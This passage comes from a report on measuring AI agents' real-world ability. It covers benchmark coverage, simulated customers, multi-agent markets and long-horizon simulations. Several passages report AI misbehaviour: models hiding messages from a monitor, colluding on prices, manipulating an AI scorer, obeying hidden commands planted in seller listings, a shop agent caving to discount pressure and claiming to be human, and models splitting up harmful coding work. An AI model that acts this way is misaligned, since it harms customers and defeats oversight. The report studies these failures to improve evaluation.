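| Formatting and similar faults | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

The first row shows that the automatic tests mostly separated working solutions from faulty ones, though they passed one faulty solution. In the other rows, solutions that passed had about as many problems as solutions that failed. In this small sample, a pass was good evidence that the code worked but almost no evidence that it was documented or easy to maintain.

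Four passing solutions are too few to estimate how often reviewers would reject one. If half of all passing solutions were acceptable, a sample of four would still have a 6% chance of containing none, and if a quarter were acceptable, the chance would be 32%. In a newer and less extreme result, reported in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, project maintainers rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software fixes, because of poor code quality and broken conventions.

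The rejected solutions still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the ones that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original task took. The estimate is rough, and it came from METR's staff rather than the projects' maintainers. Both projects are large and have unusually strict standards, so a small company might have accepted some of this code. METR also used a simple scaffold with little tuning, which probably held the agent back.

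The comparison suggests that automatic scores for code overstate agents' ability to produce finished work. It doesn't show that the gap is permanent. METR saw the agent make some progress on documentation and tests, and suggests that these abilities could improve as fast as the core ones while still lagging behind them.

### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and development, using the longer, more open-ended tasks that METR had added to its suite.

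Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, had put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. Task length would grow tenfold in a year at the faster rate, compared with 3.6-fold at METR's. The two figures cover different periods and tasks, so the change in tasks could account for part of the difference.

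Results were much weaker on the open-ended tasks, which depend on judgement. METR's staff, who design evaluations as their daily work, found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But usefulness is a demanding standard, and this result doesn't show how far short of it the designs fell. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

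A likely explanation is how developers train models. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check each answer immediately. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether the decision was good.

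Automatic scoring therefore determines both which tasks evaluators can include in a benchmark and which tasks developers can train on most easily. METR pointed out in its January note that anything a program can grade can become a training exercise. To avoid overstating real ability, an evaluator would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the developers' own, which is hard. Models have had the least practice on the tasks that benchmarks leave out for lack of a scoring program, which is a reason to expect q to be lower than p.

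The gap may shrink if developers find another source of feedback. METR suggests that AI judges could reward work that no program can check. Whether this succeeds would depend on how well the judges recognise good work, and the Remote Labor Index offers some evidence of how well they do.

### The Remote Labor Index since 2025

Human evaluators judge every project in the Remote Labor Index, so its scores don't depend on what a program can check. Scale Labs' leaderboard shows how the best results have changed. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of the benchmark's 240 projects:

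| Agent | Score | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5's result was the highest as of July 2026. It shows that models can improve quickly even at work that a program can't grade, including architecture, animation and jewellery design. It is also evidence against a simple version of the training explanation, in which models would improve only at tasks that can be checked automatically.

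Some of the rise came from better conditions. Agents originally had a budget of $30 per project. For the three newest results, the Center for AI Safety raised this to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run, and allowed up to 24 hours. Each agent worked on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The earlier agents might also have scored higher under these conditions, so the table doesn't isolate improvement in the models. However, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the same scaffold, and their scores differ greatly.

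Most of the work is still not acceptable. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's projects, and a client would have rejected all of them. One was a redesigned engagement ring, which looked much better than earlier models' attempts but had crudely rounded prongs.

The centre also tried to replace the human evaluators. It built an AI judge that opened the agent's files and the professional's files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. On four earlier models, human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of the projects on average, and the centre adjusted the judge's threshold to give about the same rate. It then applied the judge to two newer models:

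| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. The threshold that worked for older models failed once models got better at producing work that looks right. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator along with a malformed 3D model. Someone had to open the 3D file to notice the defects, and the judge was bad at operating the software.

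The same risk applies to prediction in general. An evaluator might find that scores on an easy test and a hard one were closely related for last year's models, then rely on the easy test alone. The easy test may still rank new models correctly, but its predictions of their scores on the hard test can be badly wrong after a single generation. And if developers trained models to satisfy a judge like this one, they would reward some outputs that only look good.

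### Why a score can be too high or too low

The formula for overall success also gives the size of a benchmark's error:

score − overall success = (1 − c)(p − q)

Suppose a benchmark covers 40% of the work and an agent passes 70% of its tasks. If the agent would pass 20% of the untested tasks, its overall success rate is 40%, so the score is 30 points too high. If it would pass 90%, the overall rate is 82% and the score is 12 points too low.

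Training on checkable tasks raises test scores relative to performance on other work, as does leaving out the context and coordination that real jobs need. Selecting tasks for difficulty lowers scores, and METR says that benchmark developers, itself included, mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in one or two years.

Scores can also be too low because a suite has too few long tasks. Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested. In April 2026, METR reported early results from the MirrorCode benchmark, in which agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, such as rebuilding a 16,000-line program.

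These successes came on projects with unusually precise specifications. A compiler either handles a piece of code correctly or it doesn't, and an agent can test its work thousands of times without asking anyone. Time horizons may therefore underestimate the length of projects that agents can complete when the work is of this kind, and greatly overestimate it when the work depends on judgement or on other people. A single adjustment to the score can't correct both errors.

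Models also increasingly recognise artificial tests, as METR noted when it evaluated GPT-5, so an agent may behave differently in an evaluation than on the same task in real use.

Work where one mistake can do serious harm requires evidence of very high reliability. METR says some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Epoch AI extended METR's fitted curve to a 99% success rate and found that a one-hour horizon shrank to less than a minute, though there is too little data at that end of the curve to trust the figure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Fewer than 1% of them could be allowed to be faulty, because even a perfect model would fail those. The suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed had 228 tasks across all lengths.

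## What changes when several people or AI agents take part?

When a task involves other parties, the result depends on them as well as on the agent, and they react to what the agent does.

An AI agent may deal with others in three settings. It may help one user through a long conversation, as in customer service, where the user wants help but may explain the problem badly. It may deal with several people who want different things, such as a shop's owner and its customers, and have to decide whose wishes to follow. Or it may work with other AI agents, some of which may be copies of itself. When benchmarks include another party at all, it is usually a single user, and another AI model usually plays the part.

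### Why one score is not enough

In a hypothetical example, an agent works with one other agent to assign delivery slots at a warehouse. It scores 90 out of 100 when its partner is a copy of itself, but only 40 when its partner is unfamiliar. The copies do well because they share habits. When two lorries need the same slot, both copies assume that the smaller lorry waits. An unfamiliar partner may assume that the lorry that booked later waits, so sometimes both lorries turn up and sometimes neither does.

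Neither number is the agent's true ability. If a share s of its partners are copies, its average score is

90s + 40(1 − s) = 40 + 50s

A developer that tests the agent only with copies of itself will report 90, although the agent will get 50 in a warehouse where one partner in five is a copy.

The choice of partners can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose a rival scores 75 with copies of itself and 70 with strangers, so its average is 70 + 5s, where s is the share of partners that are copies. The rival has the higher average unless more than two thirds of the partners are copies. Evaluators could publish a separate score for every partner, but ten models can form 55 different pairs and 2,002 different groups of five, counting those that include copies.

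*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a real experiment that produced a similar gap. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. When the two models had to clear a path for emergency vehicles together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers chose rules that clash, so the result shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. But each model was following the rules it had learned, so testing it alone on those rules would not have revealed the problem.

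The averages above also don't account for how real partners adapt to what the agent does. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple pricing programs on Amazon that kept adjusting to each other's prices in 2011, until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Either program would probably have looked sensible in a test against a competitor with fixed prices.

### A test with a simulated customer

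Hiring people to talk to an agent thousands of times is expensive, so evaluators use simulated users, AI models that play the part of a person. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known customer service benchmark, uses them in 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

One of the shop tasks concerns a customer called Mei Davis. It runs as follows:

1. The evaluator's software loads a database of customers, products and orders. The agent gets tools for reading and changing it, along with the shop's written policy.
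2. The simulated user gets an instruction that the agent can't see. Mei wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.
3. The simulated user opens the conversation. The agent has to find the order and notice that the policy allows only one return or exchange per order.
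4. The agent works out that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and tells her. She chooses the return, and the agent records it in the database.
5. The simulated user ends the conversation. A program checks that the database matches the one correct outcome and that the agent's messages contain both amounts.

The wording of the conversation can vary from run to run without affecting the score, a clever way to combine open conversation with automatic scoring. But every task needs exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues kept rewriting the instructions until no ambiguity remained. The test therefore can't include a customer who doesn't know what she wants, or who changes her mind when she hears the price. The program can also miss misconduct. If an agent processed the return without asking Mei to confirm, it would break the shop's policy and still pass.

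Yao and colleagues also measure reliability, since a company needs an agent that handles the same request properly every time. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that k attempts all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 54% and a pass^4 of 21%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

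In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks (pass^1), but its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task was about 25% (pass^8). If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2%, so the model must have been very reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. The customer's request was the same in every attempt, so small differences in what the two models wrote were enough to change the outcome.

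In real technical support, the customer also has to do things, such as restarting a phone. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) included this in *τ²-Bench* by giving the simulated user a simulated phone with its own settings. In the normal version of the phone tasks, the agent had to guide the user through the repair. In a second version, the agent received a summary of the problem and controlled everything itself.

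| Model | Guiding a user | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 42% | 67% |

These are old models, and current ones do far better. In a 2026 study, GPT-5.5 solved 83% to 97% of the phone tasks, depending on who played the customer. The older comparison is still useful because it separates two abilities that a single score would combine. The same model could often repair the phone by itself but not by talking someone through it.

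### How much the simulator matters

In *UserProxyBench* (2026), Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks covering phones, flights, shopping and banking, and changed only the model that played the customer. They also checked whether each simulated customer had followed its instructions.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's score | Conversations in which the customer followed every instruction |
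|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The same agent's score varied by 15 points depending on which model played the customer. On the 50 airline tasks, the agent solved 46 with one customer model and 32 with another. Each task ran only once with each customer model, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is too large for chance to explain. Anyone comparing two agents' published scores therefore needs to know whether the same model played the customer for both.

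The customer's most common fault was volunteering information too early. One customer opened by giving a name and phone number, despite instructions to wait until the agent asked. Volunteering information early hardly changed the agent's success rate, but it changed the test by leaving the agent less to find out. The agent made about one fewer tool call per successful conversation. The customer had broken at least one instruction in 24% of all the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

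In a stranger case, one simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed. An AI model wrote and applied the criteria for judging the customers, and one author checked only a small sample. The percentages in the right-hand column are therefore less certain than the agent's scores.

### Simulated users and real people

A simulated user can follow its instructions without behaving like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 original τ-bench tasks. They then had 31 AI models play the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

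The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because the simulated customers were more polite, gave more details at once and complained less. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to realism.

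More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. In a small trial with GPT-5 mini, a prompt that described how people behave made some habits more realistic but lowered the overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

The participants also rated the conversations, and their ratings often differed from the automatic score. They considered 71% of the program's failures successful, and a third of its passes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both kinds of rating can be wrong, since a customer can leave happy without knowing that the agent charged the wrong card, and a program can fail an agent that found a good alternative. But a company would learn little from the program's score about whether its customers will come back.

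Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can either underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with real people. They chose 18 shop tasks that varied in how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. They then gave the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed every time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time with Americans.

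Some of the first difference may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a 30% chance of success will fail five times in a row about one time in six, so a few tasks probably looked harder than they were. Task selection can't easily explain the second difference, because GPT-4o averaged 68% across all the shop tasks, and later results would tend to be better if the original five attempts had been unlucky. However, there were only three tasks at each difficulty level.

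The result also depended on who took part. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%, though the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were small and could have been due to chance. A single simulated customer cannot show this variation. The simulation also predicted results less accurately for the group that the agent served worse.

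Subtracting the same number of points from every simulated score can't fix these errors, because their size and direction depend on the task, the simulator and the user. Both studies tested only one agent with real people, so it is also unclear whether simulators rank agents correctly, which is what people mostly use benchmarks for. Zhou and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise, in which evaluators compare agents widely in simulation, repeat a smaller, varied set of tasks with people, and report whether the ranking holds.

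Even these studies understate how messy real customers are, because their participants were acting out someone else's problem from a written brief and had no money at stake.

### A shop with real customers

In τ-bench, the customer's wishes can conflict with the company's rules, but the company is represented only by a document. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent dealt with people who had different aims. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid going bankrupt.

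The shop run by Claudius, an AI agent, lost money, and Anthropic reports that mischievous employees talked the agent into selling items well below cost, especially tungsten cubes. Claudius also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Claudius could presumably work out that selling a tungsten cube for less than it cost would lose money. A written test of shop arithmetic would therefore have missed the main problem, which was that the agent gave in when customers pushed. This may have been a tendency to please rather than a lack of ability. The result also depended on who the customers were. Staff at an AI company are unusually keen to find out what a chatbot can be talked into, so customers in an ordinary office might have pushed less. But the staff were playing a game, and a determined fraudster would have taken more.

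For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. According to The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop began to make money, although the results were mixed overall. The chief executive was one of several changes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from adding a second agent. We also can't tell from one shop how often an agent would succeed, although the experiment did reveal a weakness that few evaluators would have thought to test.

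### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues' report, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures between AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether we want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They fail to work together |
| Conflict | Different | They miss a result that would be better for some and worse for none |
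| Collusion | At least partly shared | They cooperate when they should compete or check each other |

The driving experiment was a case of miscoordination. Both drivers wanted to let the ambulance through, but they chose incompatible ways to do it. Communication often solves this, since one agent can announce a plan and the rest can follow. It works less well when there is no time to talk or when the agents don't realise that their assumptions differ.

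Conflict can arise even when every agent faithfully serves its owner. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user benefits, but if everyone has such an assistant, nobody can get a table. They also describe GovSim, a benchmark in which agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. In such games, once one agent starts taking too much, others often respond by taking more.

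When agents collude, they harm someone outside the group. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and profit margins in markets with two competitors later rose by 28%. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. Station owners would not have needed to propose a deal. In an experiment, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text and got them past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. This matters for safety because some plans for controlling AI rely on one model to check another, and those plans fail if the models collude.

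More capable models should miscoordinate less, since they are better at communicating and predicting what others will do. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as capability increases, because these problems come from the agents' incentives. A more capable pricing agent, for example, may be better at discovering that high prices are profitable. Rising scores on ordinary capability tests are therefore a sign of less miscoordination, but not necessarily of less conflict or collusion.

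Large teams of agents have already completed difficult projects. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys long, realistic trials that researchers judge by closely reading what the agents did. In one, hundreds of agents wrote a web browser with a million lines of code. This is impressive evidence of coordination, but all the agents were working for the same people towards the same product. That makes the trial closer to the 90 than to the 40 in the warehouse example, and it reveals little about agents whose owners want different things.

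### A simulated marketplace

Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a controlled test of agents that work for different owners. Some agents shop on behalf of customers, and others sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, messages some of them, receives offers and pays for one. Bansal and colleagues score the purchase as

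benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a dish costs $10 on average, the value is $20, so a customer who gets everything they required for $9 gains $11. A customer who required live music and pays $9 at a restaurant without it loses $9. The market's total benefit is the sum of these amounts across all customers. The researchers could compare it with the best possible result because they had invented all the data.

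When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that best result. The agents did worse with a more realistic search tool, but the leading models still beat the simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

Giving the agents more options led to worse outcomes. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, total benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they found.

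The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever choosing the third. This is harmless when all the offers are equally good, as in a related test of search order where the businesses were identical. It does harm when offers differ, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that it explains part of the harm from longer lists, because more of the early offers came from unsuitable businesses.

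In a real market, sellers would notice this habit. A restaurant could gain more from replying a second sooner than from cooking better food or cutting its prices, and its competitors would then have to reply faster too. The experiment revealed the weakness that would start such a race, but it couldn't show the race itself because its businesses didn't learn from earlier sales.

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses cheat by adding fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely resisted these tricks. With GPT-4o and some smaller models, hidden commands often sent all the payments to the cheating business. A customer's result in this market therefore depended on the customer's own agent, how many businesses the search returned and whether any were dishonest. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may not have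 some of these weaknesses.

### Do safe agents make a safe group?

A group of AI agents can be unsafe even if every agent in it passes its safety tests. The driving experiment is one example, and the restaurant bookings show how a group can cause trouble when each agent does exactly what its user wants. Developers would like individual tests to be enough, because testing one model takes much less work than testing every group it might join.

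Hammond and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which Jones and colleagues asked two models to write code with security holes. Claude 3 Opus was skilled enough but usually refused, while Llama 2 70B, with its safeguards removed, would comply but lacked the skill. Each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone. When the researchers sent the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the work to Claude and the harmful parts to Llama, the combination succeeded 43% of the time. An evaluator who tested each model separately could have accurately reported that neither was much use for this task.

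However, many group failures begin as faults in a single agent, and ordinary tests can find those. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their marketplace to agents' mistakes rather than to bad incentives. An evaluator can check whether a single agent grabs the first offer by giving it three scripted offers in different orders. Before the shop opened, a test with one scripted customer who kept asking for a discount might have revealed that Claudius gave in too easily.

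The phone tasks in τ²-bench give a rough estimate of how many of an agent's failures with a user come from its own limits. GPT-4.1 failed 66% of the tasks when it had to guide a user and 48% when it worked alone. If the tasks it failed alone were mostly ones it also failed with a user, nearly three quarters of its failures with a user had nothing to do with the user. For o4-mini, the share is 57%. These shares may be a little low, because the agent received a clear summary of the problem when it worked alone, which made the tasks easier. They also come from tests with one cooperative user, and the share could be very different in a market full of competitors.

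Testing is also harder than the reply implies. Somebody has to think of the test, and the bias towards first offers became obvious only after researchers had built a whole market. A fault that is too rare to matter in one agent can still matter in a group. If 20 agents each handle one stage of a job and each makes a serious mistake 1% of the time, the job goes wrong about 18% of the time unless a later agent catches the mistake.

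Some faults appear only when a model interacts with a particular kind of partner. Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models with hidden commands, then asked it to write film reviews that would get high scores. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another AI model would score the reviews, but never when told that a person would. An evaluator who used only human graders would have concluded that the model didn't cheat.

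Evaluators can sort these cases by replaying a group failure with scripts in place of all but one of the agents. If the remaining agent still makes the mistake, they can add the script to their ordinary tests and run it cheaply on every new model. If the mistake disappears, the cause may lie in how the agents responded to each other. The price of the textbook on Amazon would have stayed normal against a scripted competitor, so only a test with both programs running could have caught the failure.

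## How can ability be measured when results take months?

A task can be long because the work takes a person a long time, because the test simulates a long period, or because the result appears long after the work ends.

| What is long | Example | When an evaluator can score it |
|---|---|---|
| The work | Writing a compiler | As soon as the agent finishes |
| The simulated period | Running a simulated shop for a year | After some hours, when the simulation ends |
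| The wait for a result | Raising a website's search ranking | Months after the agent finishes |

METR's time horizon measures only the length of the work. In its January 2026 note, METR describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace, where "serial" means that the steps depend on each other. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

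A long simulated period can involve fairly little work. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), AI agents ran a simulated vending machine, and one person tried the same job for comparison. The person completed 67 simulated days in five hours, so METR's method would treat them as roughly a five-hour task.

Search engine optimisation, which the Remote Labor Index excluded, can be quick to do but slow to show results. A consultant might spend three hours rewriting the page titles on a shop's website. That is a three-hour task, even if the shop has to wait six months to see whether its ranking improves.

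Management decisions often have slow results too. A manager can decide in an afternoon to cut the customer support budget and see savings the next month, but customers who get slow answers may not leave until their yearly contracts end. A researcher may need two years to learn whether a chosen direction works, and may never learn whether the rejected one would have been better.

Slow results are a problem for the agent as well as the evaluator, because the agent can't correct its course until it sees them. An agent might choose well before feedback arrives but respond badly to it, or the reverse. METR's January note describes a related ambiguity in very long horizons. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with no feedback at all. METR has no tasks that would settle which meaning is right.

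### Models change faster than results arrive

Evaluators can measure a slow result by letting the agent do the work and waiting, but developers replace models quickly. Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, four newer versions would be out before a twelve-month result arrived.

METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. A twelve-month trial of that model starting the same month would have been nearly finished when Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Andon Labs had already tested Claude Opus 5.

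Petersson's 2026 talk *Vending-Bench* describes how Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. The café lost money for a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the company switched to GPT-5.5, which seemed to do better. But Gemini had managed the café during its launch, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand, and GPT-5.5 took over under different conditions. The café's accounts therefore can't show which model is the better manager.

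A trial result still has some value after the developer has replaced the model, because the developer needs to know if a year of use harmed people. But a company deciding this month whether to release a new model can't wait for a trial that ends next year, so evaluators need faster substitutes.

### Early measurements in place of later results

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a later result. Medical researchers rely on surrogates so that they can measure cholesterol after three months instead of counting heart attacks after ten years. Surrogates can fail badly. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which they reasonably expected to prevent deaths. In 1989 a randomised trial called CAST reported that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but raised the death rate.

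In the same year, the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for a good surrogate. Let Z be the treatment, S the early measurement and T the final result. The surrogate must help to predict the result, and it must also satisfy

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, once we know the early measurement, knowing which treatment produced it tells us nothing more about the final result.

This condition fails in the following invented case. An agent proposes two plans for raising a shop's pages in search results, either buying links from other websites or writing useful guides. The shop tries each plan on 100 pages and counts how many rank highly after a month and after a year.

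| | Buying links | Writing guides |
|---|---|---|
| Pages ranking highly after a month | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, still high after a year | 18 (30%) | 28 (70%) |
| Pages not ranking highly after a month | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, high after a year | 4 (10%) | 12 (20%) |
| **Total high after a year** | **22** | **40** |

Buying links produced 60 high-ranking pages after a month, compared with 40 under the other plan, but only 22 after a year, compared with 40. Perhaps the search engine detected the bought links and stopped counting them. The condition fails because a page that ranked highly after a month had a 30% chance of still ranking highly after a year if its links were bought, compared with 70% under the other plan.

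Under both plans, pages that rose early were still more likely to rank highly after a year. An evaluator who had tested only one plan would have seen this and might have trusted early rises to compare plans. The comparison would have been correct if the chances of ranking highly had been the same under both plans, say 50% for pages that rose early and 15% for the rest. Buying links would then have finished with 36 highly ranked pages and writing guides with 29.

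Evaluators need final results to check Prentice's condition, so they have to wait at least once. They could then use the surrogate for later models, but only if those models' plans work in the same way as the earlier models' plans. This is a risky assumption about AI agents, since a more capable agent may find a new way to raise the early number. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index became unreliable in much the same way when newer models arrived.

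### Simulated time

A simulation can cover a year of activity in a few hours. In Vending-Bench, the agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It finds products, orders them from wholesalers by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next day. Most runs take five to ten hours of real time. The score is the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

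GPT-4o plays the wholesalers, using information about real companies from a web search. A formula determines how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a normal price, a normal level of sales and a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. If sales fall by 1.5% for each 1% rise in price, a price 10% above normal cuts them by 15%. The simulator then adjusts for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise.

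In the 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human. But in its worst run, it sold nothing and finished with $476. In its shortest run, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the agent's memory filled up, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the cause.

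This is a good test of whether an agent can keep doing simple things sensibly for a long time, but not of decisions with slow results, because the sales formula doesn't include how the agent treated customers earlier. An agent could overcharge customers for a month, and they would buy as much as ever once it lowered the price. The main delay the agent has to plan for is the few days between an order and its delivery.

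Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in that year. Vending Times reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a competitive version where several agents run machines near each other. Competition can lower profits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

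*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) criticises Vending-Bench because a language model playing a supplier may reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. Its simulation uses explicit rules for almost everything. An agent starts with $1 million and runs a software company for 500 simulated days, and its decisions have delayed effects. If it neglects customer support, customers become less satisfied, the company's reputation falls and fewer new customers arrive. The agent can't see satisfaction directly, so it has to infer it from cancellations, complaints and simulated social media.

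Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million, and none did so consistently over three runs. A simple rule-based program beat all of them. Its programmers may have known how the simulator worked, which would have given it an advantage the agents lacked. Even so, the result shows that a steady strategy existed and that the models didn't find it.

The two simulations also rank models differently. Petersson reports that Opus 4.7 did better on Vending-Bench than Opus 4.8 and Fable, and suggests that Anthropic had dropped some training in business skills. On CEO-Bench, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 beat Opus 4.7. Each model ran only a few times, so chance may explain part of the difference, but it would still be unwise to treat either score as a measure of general business ability. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a final balance also reveals little about why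 an agent did well. Some newer simulations therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions.

More fundamentally, designers must decide in advance how each action leads to its later results. They can do this reasonably well for a vending machine. For search engine optimisation, they would have to reproduce a search engine's ranking system and the reactions of competing websites. For a choice of research direction, they would have to know already which direction succeeds, which would make the research unnecessary.

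Agents sometimes notice that the world is simulated. Petersson describes a run in which Fable considered refusing a refund for a faulty item because the customer wasn't real. Andon Labs now tries to avoid this by copying the history of a real business up to some moment and simulating what follows. It used this method to replay a request that its AI-run radio station had received for a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never.

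Copying a real business at the point of a decision lets evaluators repeat that decision, which they can't do in the business itself. But everything that happens in the copy after that point is simulated, so it can't show what the decision would have led to months later.

### Past decisions and live forecasts

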